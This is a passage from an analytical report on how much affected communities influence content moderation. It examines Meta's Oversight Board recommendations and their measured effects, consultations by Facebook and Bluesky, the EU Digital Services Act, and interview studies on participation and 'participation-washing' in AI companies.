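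Finding suitable people in 2,000 communities would be much harder, and they would have to update the labels as language changed. Missed abuse also takes more work to measure. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, reviewers would have to read about 540,000 randomly chosen posts to find 540 violations. Platforms can narrow the search with existing classifiers, but those miss abuse that a community might recognise. Uli's team partly avoided this problem by asking activists for slurs to search for, although it also used existing models to choose which tweets to label.

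Kuo and colleagues expect their method to transfer best to groups with their own norms and moderators, such as subreddits and Facebook groups. A religious minority scattered across a platform has no shared page where members can argue about definitions and no administrator who can switch the software off.

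## What platforms changed after consulting

Communities that don't run their own space need a company to act on what they tell it. Policy tracing is one way to check whether it did. A researcher takes a piece of outside input and follows it through public records until the trail stops. A complete trail has five parts:

1. Someone outside the company complains or makes a proposal.
2. A body that the company listens to turns this into a recommendation.
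3. The company replies, and either commits to something or declines.
4. The company changes a rule, a tool or a way of working.
5. Somebody measures a difference in what the system removes or leaves up.

Dates can show that advice came too late to cause a change, but not whether the platform would have made the change anyway. The longest public records of recommendations and what followed come from Meta's Oversight Board, because Meta has to respond publicly to each recommendation and the Board's staff check what happens next.

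### How the Oversight Board works

Meta created the Oversight Board in 2020 to review some of its hardest moderation decisions. Its 21 members are experts from around the world. They don't represent the groups a decision affects, although those groups can write to them.

Users can appeal to the Oversight Board once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals process, and Meta can also refer cases (Oversight Board, 2024). The Board chooses which cases to hear. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions in 2024, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. A third of the appeals came from the United States and Canada, 7% from Central and South Asia, and 3% from sub-Saharan Africa. The Board can partly correct this imbalance when it picks cases, but it can only pick from those that users or Meta submit.

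The Board also invites public comments and received 3,250 in 2024. In its five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, it credits more than 11,000 comments with helping shape its decisions. It doesn't identify any recommendation that would have been different without them, or break the comments down by who wrote them. Members also hear from experts and question Meta, so a recommendation that matches a comment may have come from somewhere else. The Board could test the comments' influence by recording members' provisional views before they read any, then publishing those views with the final decision.

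Meta must follow the Oversight Board's ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law. It must also respond within 60 days to the Board's recommendations about Meta's rules and systems, but it can decline them. Outsiders therefore have delegated power over individual posts but only a consultative role on rules and systems.

The Board doesn't always side with the people a post targets. Meta's human rights report for 2025 (Meta, 2026) describes a case about two video posts, one of someone confronting a transgender woman for using a women's bathroom and one of a transgender athlete who had won a race. A majority of the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave both posts up. The Board could have fully heard transgender people's views in that case and still ruled against them.

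### Counting what Meta implemented

The five-year review says Meta "has implemented 75%" of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. The annual report's August 2025 figures support a much lower percentage.

| Status of the recommendation | Number | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
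| Meta is working on it | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it, or already did, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, omitted or reframed it | 72 | 23% |

Only about a third of the recommendations had led to a change that outsiders could confirm, even in part. The 75% figure makes sense only if it includes work in progress and changes for which Meta has published no proof. The annual report gives a similar figure, 74%, but says plainly that it includes both. (The numbers in the table would make it 77%, and the Board doesn't explain the difference.)

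Meta may well have made many of the changes it hasn't documented, but its labels can also overstate what it has done. On its *Oversight Board recommendations* page, "Implementing in Full" covers both recommendations Meta has implemented and those it says it will implement. Turner (2026) writes in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. In the report's appendix, Meta lists 6 of 43 policy recommendations and 7 of 30 enforcement recommendations as complete. Most of the others were in progress or long-term work.

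Confirmed changes are also more often to content rules than to enforcement. *Burden of Proof*, by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues on the Board's staff, describes how they check Meta's claims. In December 2023, 51% of the recommendations with proof of implementation asked for changes to Meta's content rules, and 29% asked for changes to enforcement. Among recommendations still in progress, 28% were about content rules and 47% were about enforcement. Only Meta can see whether its classifiers and reviewers have changed, while anyone can read a new rule.

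### The word "shaheed"

One of the few recommendations with a measured effect concerns "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr". Meta used to remove posts that applied it to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, because it assumed the word was praise. Meta told the Board that "shaheed" led to more removals under its rules than any other word.

In 2024 the Oversight Board found that people use "shaheed" in many ways, not all of them admiring. In a policy advisory opinion, it recommended that Meta allow the word unless a post also contained signs of violence or praised a designated person or group. Meta accepted most of the advice and ended its blanket ban. Meta's change clearly followed from this advice, but it is harder to tell what influence communities had. The Board's summaries don't mention a community group or public comment that persuaded it, and because Meta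 requests these opinions, the company may already have been thinking about a change.

The Board's data team then counted posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. The daily number was 19.5% higher from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. The team collected 31,498 posts in total, which implies a rise from roughly 72 to 86 posts a day.

Some of that rise was probably unrelated to the rule change. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas in late September and October 2024, as the second period was starting, and many people would have written about martyrs whatever Meta allowed. The Board could have compared posts using "shaheed" with posts using a related word that Meta had never restricted. If posts with that word had risen by 15% over the same months, the rule change would account for a rise of only about 4%.

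The count also doesn't measure mistakes. More posts stayed up, but nobody has reported how many were harmless and how many praised violence. The data also excludes posts with fewer than 50,000 views, a number most people's posts never reach. Even so, the change very likely reduced over-removal of Arabic posts, because a rule that had caused so many removals no longer applied automatically, though the size of the reduction is unknown.

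### A slogan from the Iranian protests

The five-year review also reports a 29% rise in Instagram posts containing "marg bar Khamenei", a slogan against Iran's Supreme Leader at the time. It literally means "death to Khamenei", but protesters used it to mean "down with Khamenei". In July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon with the slogan, and Meta removed it as a threat. The Board reversed the decision and recommended that Meta allow the slogan in the context of the protests, restore the posts it had wrongly removed and publish how many there were.

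Meta said it had done this but gave no numbers. Shiffman and colleagues therefore looked for restored posts using CrowdTangle, a tool for searching public posts. After the decision, they repeated a search for the slogan that a consultancy had run in October 2022, covering the same three months of posts. A post that appeared only in the second search had presumably been restored.

The 29% figure makes the evidence for a rise look much stronger than it is. The first search found 94 Instagram posts and the second found 102, an increase of 9%. Facebook posts fell from 504 to 488. Before comparing the searches, the team dropped ten accounts, with one post each, that had disappeared by the second search, because their owners might have deleted the posts. That is a reasonable worry, but dropping posts that vanished makes the comparison more likely to show a rise. Even with this step, the team found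 no significant change on Facebook.

The Instagram result depends on 18 posts that Shiffman and colleagues assumed Meta had restored. They say they can't be sure of this and warn readers to interpret the result cautiously. The five-year review repeats the figure without the warning. Meta's policy change is well documented, but its effect on the number of posts is not.

### Where other trails stop

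The case most closely related to affected communities ended before Meta made any specific change. In 2021 Meta removed a picture by an Indigenous artist that referred to the discovery of unmarked graves at a residential school for Indigenous children in Canada. Its software had wrongly classified the picture as hate speech, and a moderator had agreed. The Board restored the picture and asked Meta to measure how accurately it moderates art and other posts that condemn abuses, including whether reviewers' locations affect their accuracy.

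Meta replied that it had no ready sample of such posts and that experts would have to label them by hand. Thirteen months after the recommendation, it gave the Board a precision figure for hate speech enforcement as a whole, which it described as "consistently very high". Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and the overall figure reveals very little about errors affecting a small group. Suppose Meta removes 100,000 posts as hate speech and 5,000 of the removals are mistakes, including 200 that affect posts by Indigenous artists. Preventing all 200 would raise precision only from 95% to 95.2%.

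Shiffman and colleagues conclude that Meta declined to study the community because doing so would have taken resources from work it considered more important. The Board's ruling restored the artist's picture, so the consultation wasn't just for show. But the appeal corrected one mistake and didn't reveal how often Meta makes similar ones.

After Meta's software removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer, the Board recommended better detection of such posts. Meta improved its classifier and reported that, in one 30-day period in 2023, this sent 2,500 posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. A second new classifier did the same for another 1,000. Meta wouldn't or couldn't say how many breast cancer posts it had removed in total. The changes could have nearly solved the problem if it had been removing 3,000 a month by mistake, but would have made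 little difference if it had been removing 100,000. Meta also didn't report how many of the posts the reviewers left up.

On the Oversight Board's advice, Meta began letting users explain themselves when they appeal a removal. In February 2024 it received more than 7 million appeals over hateful conduct, and 80% of the users added an explanation. This shows that people wanted the option, but not whether it corrected more mistakes. To find that out, Meta would have to compare how often appeals succeeded with and without an explanation, ideally after offering the option to randomly chosen users.

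After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to develop a way to measure its efforts to protect elections and to publish the results. In June 2025 Meta confirmed that it had a framework with eight "pillars". The Board welcomed it but noted that it had not seen the framework in use. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still publishes mostly counts of activity, such as accounts removed, and no measure of how well its enforcement works. Meta had recently taken down an account belonging to the American "No Kings" protest movement and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election. These two mistakes don't prove that the framework failed, since Meta might have made more without it, but nobody outside the company can tell without the results the Board asked Meta to publish.

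A recommendation can also have effects several steps later. After Meta removed a user's post sharing an Al Jazeera report, the Board asked for an independent study of possible bias, which led to BSR's review of Meta's conduct in Israel and Palestine. Meta later deployed a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew and promised to hire more reviewers who knew the relevant dialects. One user's appeal thus led to a change in enforcement, but there is no measurement of how that change affected errors.

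### Trusted Partners

Meta also takes reports of harmful posts from Trusted Partners, a network of civil society groups and researchers in 113 countries. Meta says in its human rights report that the programme led it to remove more than 60,000 posts in 2025. That year, partners in the Democratic Republic of Congo warned Meta about escalating violence in the country's east, and it activated its crisis rules in response. It then asked partners about false claims that might lead to violence.

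Meta had been following that conflict since 2021 and might have acted anyway. But in a crisis, a warning that brings a decision forward by a week could prevent harm even if it changes nothing else.

Speed has also been the main complaint about the programme. Internews, a partner and non-profit that supports local media, reported in 2023 that some partners had waited months for an answer, even on urgent threats. The Board raised similar concerns in a case about gang violence in Haiti. According to its annual report, Meta resolved 69% of partners' cases within five days in the second quarter of 2022 and 81% two years later, while the amount of content they sent grew fourfold.

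The rate improved, but the backlog may still have grown. If the number of cases also grew fourfold, then for every 31 that took longer than five days in 2022, there were 76 in 2024. The figures also don't show how long the slowest cases took or which countries they came from. Quick answers about a war in the news could make Meta's average look fine even if it answered slowly about a war that wasn't being covered.

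### The changes of January 2025

On its own initiative, Meta has made much larger changes than any of these. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and rewrote its rules on hateful conduct. It dropped restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on referring to women as "household objects or property", according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). It also narrowed its automated scanning to severe violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud.

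Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the old approach had caused "too many mistakes and too much censorship". This is a serious argument, because overactive software also removes harmless posts by members of minorities, and less scanning reduces wrongful removals. But Meta gave no examples or error rates, so nobody could check whether the mistakes it was preventing outnumbered the abusive posts it would now miss.

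The new rules also make that comparison harder. A post that calls gay people mentally ill used to count as a missed violation if Meta left it up, but it no longer does because the rules now allow it. Meta could therefore record fewer missed violations while gay users see more abuse than before.

The Board called the change hasty and made 17 recommendations about it. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) cites the end of US fact-checking as a sign of the Board's limited influence. In the same article, a critic, Penfrat, argues that effective oversight would need a bigger, faster body with the power to change how Meta's platforms work.

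Meta's human rights report lists the impact of these changes among the main subjects the company discussed with civil society groups, academics and regulators in 2025. People consulted about the impact of a change can help soften it, but by then the company has already made the main decision. To show that it consulted on the decision itself, Meta would need to publish what it asked affected groups before January and what they answered.

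### Community Notes in Latin America

Meta replaced American fact-checkers with its own version of X's Community Notes. In September 2026 it announced tests in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, from Mexico to Argentina. This time it had asked the Board for advice first. The Board's opinion on the expansion, published earlier that year, warned that notes could contribute to harm in countries with repressive governments, political violence or organised disinformation.

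Meta followed part of the advice. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, reports that users can sign up to contribute, but that during the test the public won't see any notes and professional fact-checking will continue. The Oversight Board (2026) welcomed the caution but said Meta had not yet sent the report the Board had requested on the criteria for judging each country's risks. The Board also wanted data on how the programme was working in the United States before Meta expanded it, and urged Meta not to treat notes as a replacement for fact-checking. Meta had told the Board that the two serve different purposes, yet its announcement referred to phasing out fact-checking.

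Fact-checkers object too. According to *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026), LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, asked Meta not to let its Community Notes test replace the fact-checking programme. The programme pays some of these organisations, so they have an obvious interest in keeping it, but their objection could still be valid.

Meta argues that users can produce notes faster and in greater numbers than professionals can produce fact-checks, according to Yaktu's *Meta teste les notes d’utilisateurs dans 16 pays d’Amérique latine* (2026). Meta's American figures don't settle whether this is true. In a year and a half, 1.4 million contributors produced more than 50,000 notes, and over 200 million people saw one in July 2026. Mündges compares this with the 49 million posts in the European Union that carried a fact-checking label in 2025.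 The comparison exaggerates the difference in work done, because software copies one fact-check onto every duplicate of a false post, while each note applies to a single post. But the copying is what matters to readers, because it determines how many false posts carry a warning.

Meta says it will evaluate each country separately and take local needs into account, but it hasn't said what result would make it keep fact-checkers. A test with hidden notes can measure how many notes win approval and how quickly, but not whether they affect what people believe or share. While fact-checkers and contributors are working on the same platform, Meta could also use the test to compare their verdicts on the same posts and count how many false rumours about Indigenous people or migrants each group caught. It can't make that comparison in a country once it ends fact-checking there.

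### A vote, a draft and a legal duty

In 2009, Facebook promised to follow the result of user votes on its main policies if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, it asked users to approve changes that included abolishing these votes. About 669,000 people voted, and 88% objected. But Facebook had more than a billion users by then, so a binding result required over 300 million votes, and the company adopted the changes.

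This comes close to consultation theatre. Users could in principle have stopped the change, but Facebook had set a threshold about 450 times the turnout. However, it had published the threshold in advance and didn't pretend that users had approved the change. The case is also unusually easy to trace because Facebook published its proposal before the vote and adopted it afterward.

Bluesky, a smaller social network, asked for comments on draft community guidelines in August 2025. It reported more than 14,000 responses, including worries about the effect on creative work and marginalised groups, and revised the guidelines before they took effect that October. A published draft is usually the best available evidence of what the rules would have been without consultation. Readers can compare it with the final text and look for changes that commenters asked for. However, the company may have made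 some edits for its own reasons, and the revised guidelines don't show how moderators apply them.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create, including risks to fundamental rights. Its preamble says they should, where appropriate, involve representatives of the groups that may be affected. The platforms published their first assessments in late 2024, and civil society organisations complained that they saw little sign in them that affected groups had been meaningfully involved. Few of these critics would be satisfied with a list of meetings, and an assessment would be more useful if it set out what each group said, which risk or safeguard the platform changed as a result, and why it rejected other suggestions.

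### Mistakes that never happen

Companies can reasonably argue that tracing published rule changes misses what may be the most useful advice, which stops a bad rule before anyone outside the company sees it. For example, a platform might plan to ban a word, then drop the plan when a community group explains that its members use the word at funerals. No post comes down, nobody appeals, and there is no old rule to compare with a new one, so a researcher who looks only at published changes would conclude that the meeting achieved nothing.

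Meta says it consulted more than 615 people and organisations in 65 countries on policy development in 2025, and hundreds more on matters such as forecasting risks and enforcement. At least one of those conversations probably prevented a mistake, because the people who write moderation rules can't know every dialect or custom. Asking also takes less effort than repairing the damage later. So a lack of visible changes is weak evidence that consultation is only for show.

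A company that ignored everything it heard could make the same argument, since its record would look the same from outside. Companies have the drafts, so they could show whether consultation changed them. A platform could date and store each draft rule before consulting anyone, log the objections, and let an independent auditor compare the draft with the rule it adopted. It could then publish only a count, such as 12 of 40 drafts changed, without revealing the rules it abandoned.

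A platform could also run an experiment by taking 40 minor rules due for revision, discussing a random 20 with affected communities before adopting them, and putting the other 20 through its usual process. After a year, it could compare how many wrongful removals each set had caused in those communities. It would have to leave out rules where a mistake could endanger someone. With 20 rules in each group, it could detect only a large effect, but the effect should be large if consultation prevents as many errors as companies believe.

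The table lists the consultations with a specific result to trace. "Comparison" means evidence of what the company would have done without the consultation.

| Consultation | What was asked | What changed | Who reports it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shaheed" opinion | When to allow the word | Blanket ban ended; more widely viewed posts contain the word | Oversight Board | Before and after only |
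| Iranian slogan | Whether it is a threat | Meta allowed it during the protests | Meta and the Board | Before and after only, few posts |
| Indigenous artist's picture | Whether to restore it, and how accurate Meta is on similar posts | Picture restored; no figures for similar posts | The Board's staff | None |
| Breast cancer posts | How to stop wrongful removals | New classifiers send more posts to reviewers | Meta | None |
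| Election framework | How to measure Meta's efforts | Framework announced; no public measure of effectiveness | Meta and the Board | None |
| Trusted Partners | Which posts are dangerous | More than 60,000 removals in 2025 | Meta | None |
| Community Notes abroad | Where and how to expand | Limited test; risk criteria still missing in September 2026 | Oversight Board | Possible while fact-checking continues |
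| Facebook vote, 2012 | Whether to accept new policies | Nothing; votes abolished | Facebook | The published proposal |
| Bluesky guidelines, 2025 | What to change in a draft | Text revised | Bluesky | The published draft |

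## What interviews and project reviews show about who holds the power to decide

Published records show what a company announced after a consultation, but seldom who in the company decided what to do with the advice. To find out, researchers have interviewed employees and outside advisers, and have read accounts of finished projects to see which decisions participants could influence. These methods can show why a company consults, how a project usually runs and who signs off on the result, but finding out whether the system then removed different posts requires measurements from the system itself.

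### Inside the AI labs

Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 people for *Going public* (2023) between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at commercial AI labs, from start-ups to large companies, and three were outside experts on public participation.

Most interviewees thought well of participation but had little experience of it. They tended to list methods they had heard of, and most often mentioned asking outside experts, rather than members of the public, for feedback on a product. Groves and colleagues concluded that the labs' projects gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs.

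Interviewees said that participation takes time and money and that its benefits are hard to measure. One person who wanted more of it still thought making language models truthful was a higher priority. Teams worked in isolation, often with nobody clearly responsible for participation and no reward for those who took it on. Many interviewees worried about exploiting the people they consulted, and one recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Labs also had little reason to publish details of their work, which might help competitors or attract bad publicity.

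Involving the public was also harder with general-purpose AI because people had nothing specific to discuss. One interviewee recalled a project in which members of the public talked about the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company didn't find it useful. Moderation should be easier, since a company can show people a post and ask whether it should stay up.

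Groves and colleagues recruited partly among people already interested in participation. If even these people knew of few participatory projects, such projects were probably rare. But the isolation they described weakens that inference, because employees may not know what other teams are doing.

### What changed after 2023

The interviews ended about two months after the release of ChatGPT, and some of their findings are now out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published detailed accounts of their public input exercises, so a lack of reward doesn't always stop labs from publishing this work. Both companies also made lasting changes to the rules for their released models afterwards. The finding about power has held up better, because each company alone chose which of the public's ideas to adopt in those models.

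Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) studied a wider range of companies in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and campaign groups. The documents recommended involving outsiders to rebalance power over decisions, understand how people will use a system, anticipate risks, build trust and allow public scrutiny. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Most survey questions were about one system the person had worked on, so the answers describe practice better than general opinions would.

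Companies mainly involved people for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with rules. Kallina and colleagues conclude that this does little for the aims in the guidance. But they recruited 99 of their 130 participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and covered many industries, so the results may not describe the leading AI labs or social media platforms.

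A commercial motive can also help an affected community. A platform that wants more Arabic-speaking users has a business reason to stop deleting their harmless posts. This motive helps less when a group is small and brings in little revenue, or when its abusers bring in more revenue than the group does.

In *Participatory AI & Social Justice* (April 2026), Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues still described participation in AI as mostly short-term and consultative. The paper introduces a conference panel and summarises earlier research, so it reflects what specialists believe but adds no new measurements.

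### Which decisions were open to participants

To tally what participants in AI projects could influence, Delgado and colleagues searched computing conferences for papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods, and found 80. The systems served fields such as education, healthcare and content moderation. Two of the researchers coded each paper for why the project involved people, what was open to discussion, who took part and how. They settled disagreements by talking them through.

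| What happened in the project | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leads chose who took part | 74 |
| Researchers collected people's preferences or values, for example by survey | 68 |
| Researchers did this and engaged people only once | 57 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had input into the model, its objective or its thresholds | 8 |
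| Community members took part from start to finish | 3 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

Delgado and colleagues call the field largely consultative but give no single figure for projects that only consulted participants. The closest figure is the 57 projects (71%) that engaged people once. For moderation, the row on models and thresholds may matter most because it covers the trade-off between over-removal and under-removal. At most a tenth of the projects let participants comment on models and thresholds.

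The zero in the last row partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. If a community had persuaded a team to abandon AI, the team would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system, so we can't use the count to estimate how often communities stop a project. The count also depends on what authors chose to report about their own work. There are no separate figures for moderation.

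Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who had worked on these papers, who said that deadlines, budgets and targets set by management had forced them to scale back their plans. Many teams used stand-ins for the people affected. One interviewee had asked colleagues from a relevant demographic group to speak for it, but admitted that people who work at technology companies might be "strange in different ways". A platform could similarly ask its gay employees about a rule on homophobic abuse. They might spot an obvious mistake, but they depend on the company for their jobs.

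Other teams trained a model to predict what people would want, as jury learning does. In one such project, about how to allocate resources, many people's priorities changed during the exercise. Some first thought of their own needs and then began to consider poorer areas. A model trained on their first answers would have represented views they no longer held.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) covers 131 projects, mostly in public, civic and humanitarian work. It includes only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, which leaves out many of the kind that Delgado and colleagues found most often. Its more encouraging results therefore don't show that practice has improved since Delgado's count. Participants had a role in defining the problem in 85 projects and in governance in 72. Even among these projects, they rarely had a role in training a model (16 projects)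 or developing one (9).

### What moderation professionals saw

For *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), Lindsay Blackwell ran six online workshops in June and July 2022 with 33 people who work on moderation or study it. They came from technology companies, universities and non-profits, and had a combined 230 years of experience. The workshops took place before Elon Musk bought Twitter and before Meta rewrote its rules in January 2025. Most participants were Western, and outsourced moderators were largely absent.

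One participant, whose organisation was in Meta's Trusted Partners network, described unpaid work reporting death and rape threats that would otherwise have stayed up. The same person had brought together groups from several countries to compile lists of homophobic and transphobic terms for Facebook, but said "we never see them applied".

That is good evidence that people worked without pay or a proper answer, but not that Facebook ignored the lists. If engineers had used the lists to train a classifier, nobody outside the company could have seen it. Facebook could have told the contributors which terms it adopted. It could also have checked samples of posts containing those terms, from before and after adopting them, for abuse it had missed and harmless posts it had removed.

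Other people had influence without any formal role. When two participants drew a diagram of how moderation works, they included a channel for "random issues encountered by friends of the C-suite", meaning top executives. Del Harvey, formerly Twitter's vice president for trust and safety, recalled that friends had told Dick Costolo, who ran the company from 2010 to 2015, that users needed only to mute other accounts, not block them. Twitter acted on this advice and removed blocking, but the change lasted only about six hours.

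Advice from outsiders can also fail to change moderation even after a company accepts it, because the steps reviewers follow may not match the policy. One participant called this "the gap between policy and protocol". Outsourced moderators are often the first to see such problems, but another participant said they feel they have no voice.

### The argument about participation-washing

Experiences like these lie behind the charge of "participation-washing", a term that Sloane and colleagues apply to machine learning. The charge combines three claims:

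1. Companies depend on unpaid or hidden labour and present it as participation.
2. They ask for input only after making the main choices.
3. The record of having involved people then protects the company from criticism.

If all three are true, participation benefits the company and leaves its power intact.

The Trusted Partner's account supports the part of the first claim about unpaid work, but it comes from only one person. There is less evidence that companies relabel such work as participation. Sloane and colleagues mostly describe labour that nobody calls participation, such as sorting photos to pass a reCAPTCHA test, which also produces training data. They want companies to recognise this labour as participation so that people can refuse to do it or be paid for it.

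The second claim has the best support, mainly from Delgado's counts. *The Right to AI* (2025) and *The urban right to AI* (2026) also warn that people who join late have little influence over basic choices. But both rely on Arnstein and other earlier writers for this point, so they hardly count as independent confirmation.

Late advice may also be less of a problem in moderation than in the design of a new product. Platforms revise their rules and prompts often, so advice that comes too late for one version may be in time for the next. Other choices are harder to change later, such as entering a country without enough reviewers who speak its languages.

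None of these studies tested the third claim. An interviewee in Groves's study worried about creating a "marketing veneer of responsible AI" and summed up the company's attitude as "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." The same person told the story about being sent back for a different answer, so the study's most striking evidence of bad faith comes from one employee of one large company.

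Some of the interviews count against the third claim. The same employee said that five years of bad headlines had not affected the company's share price or revenue. If so, the company had little to be protected from. Labs would also have a reason to publish records of participation if those records reliably protected companies, but interviewees saw little reason to publish them. A company might still gain by announcing that it had consulted people while keeping the details private.

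To test this, researchers could describe a harmful moderation mistake to participants, tell half of them that the company had consulted the affected group beforehand, and ask everyone how much they blamed the company. Pan found that people rate decisions higher when told that an expert panel made them, which suggests that consultation might reduce blame. It might also increase blame if people thought the company had ignored a warning.

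*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) defines participation more strictly, as documented influence that someone can link to a change in the system or its governance. A platform that kept records to this standard would find it hard to pass off an empty consultation as a real one. For the Facebook term lists, the records would show which lists went into which classifier. But the definition could exclude advice that persuaded a company to keep a good rule.

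### Influence without a vote

Several practitioners in Delgado's study defended limited participation. One said that it often amounted to two hours of someone's time but was "better than nothing". Delgado and colleagues respond that it can be worse than nothing if it exploits people, strengthens those who already dominate a community or takes the place of something more meaningful. Which view is right depends on whether the company would otherwise have consulted nobody or used a standing panel with real authority.

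People without a vote can still supply facts the company lacks. Italian Wikipedia's patrollers got a faulty word list corrected this way. Supplying facts works best when both sides want the same result, as they did there, and is less likely to work when the correction would cost the company money.

Participants can also change which subjects a company considers, provided it lets them raise their own. Members of the public were able to propose the disability principle to Anthropic because they were free to write new statements. A survey with only ready-made options would have missed the idea.

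Finally, consultation can make a harm harder to ignore. A company that has a written warning on file can't say it didn't know, so a record of involvement can hurt the company as well as protect it. This works only if the people who gave the warning are free to publish it and somebody with influence cares. One of Blackwell's participants credited pressure from users and advertisers for Reddit's action against communities such as r/fatpeoplehate and r/beatingwomen. The users had no vote and may have achieved little without the advertisers. Another participant noted that platforms have duties to investors but no comparable binding duty to the communities they harm.

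### Whether an affected group should have full control

All these forms of influence leave the final decision with the company. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue that people affected by AI need real power, including the power to refuse a system altogether. They are responding to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who argues that participation is slow and expensive and can lead to worse-informed decisions. In his view, AI doesn't coerce people in any new way that would justify these drawbacks.

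Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts use it. This argument is more convincing for courts than for social networks, which people can leave, though a shopkeeper who leaves may lose most of her customers and a migrant may lose touch with relatives abroad. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that involving everyone is impractical and would give the power to decide to representatives of the affected groups.

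Full control by one group could still be unfair to another. A volunteer moderator in Blackwell's workshops mentioned a swear word that is unacceptable in the United States but ordinary in Australia. A single global rule written by Americans who find the word misogynistic would remove harmless Australian posts, while one written by Australians would make those Americans put up with the insult. Delgado and colleagues do not go as far as saying that every project should hand over control.

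This is a weaker objection to sharing power. Meta already shares power over individual posts with the Oversight Board, and a platform could let an affected group delay a new rule until the company publishes a response to the group's objections. The objection also has little force against personal filters like Uli.

Many of the workshop participants favoured smaller spaces that members govern themselves, where people who dislike the rules can go elsewhere. One compared maintaining such a space to picking up litter in a community garden. Another liked the idea but said that on a commercial platform, it would be as if the agricultural company Monsanto came in and sold the garden's vegetables.
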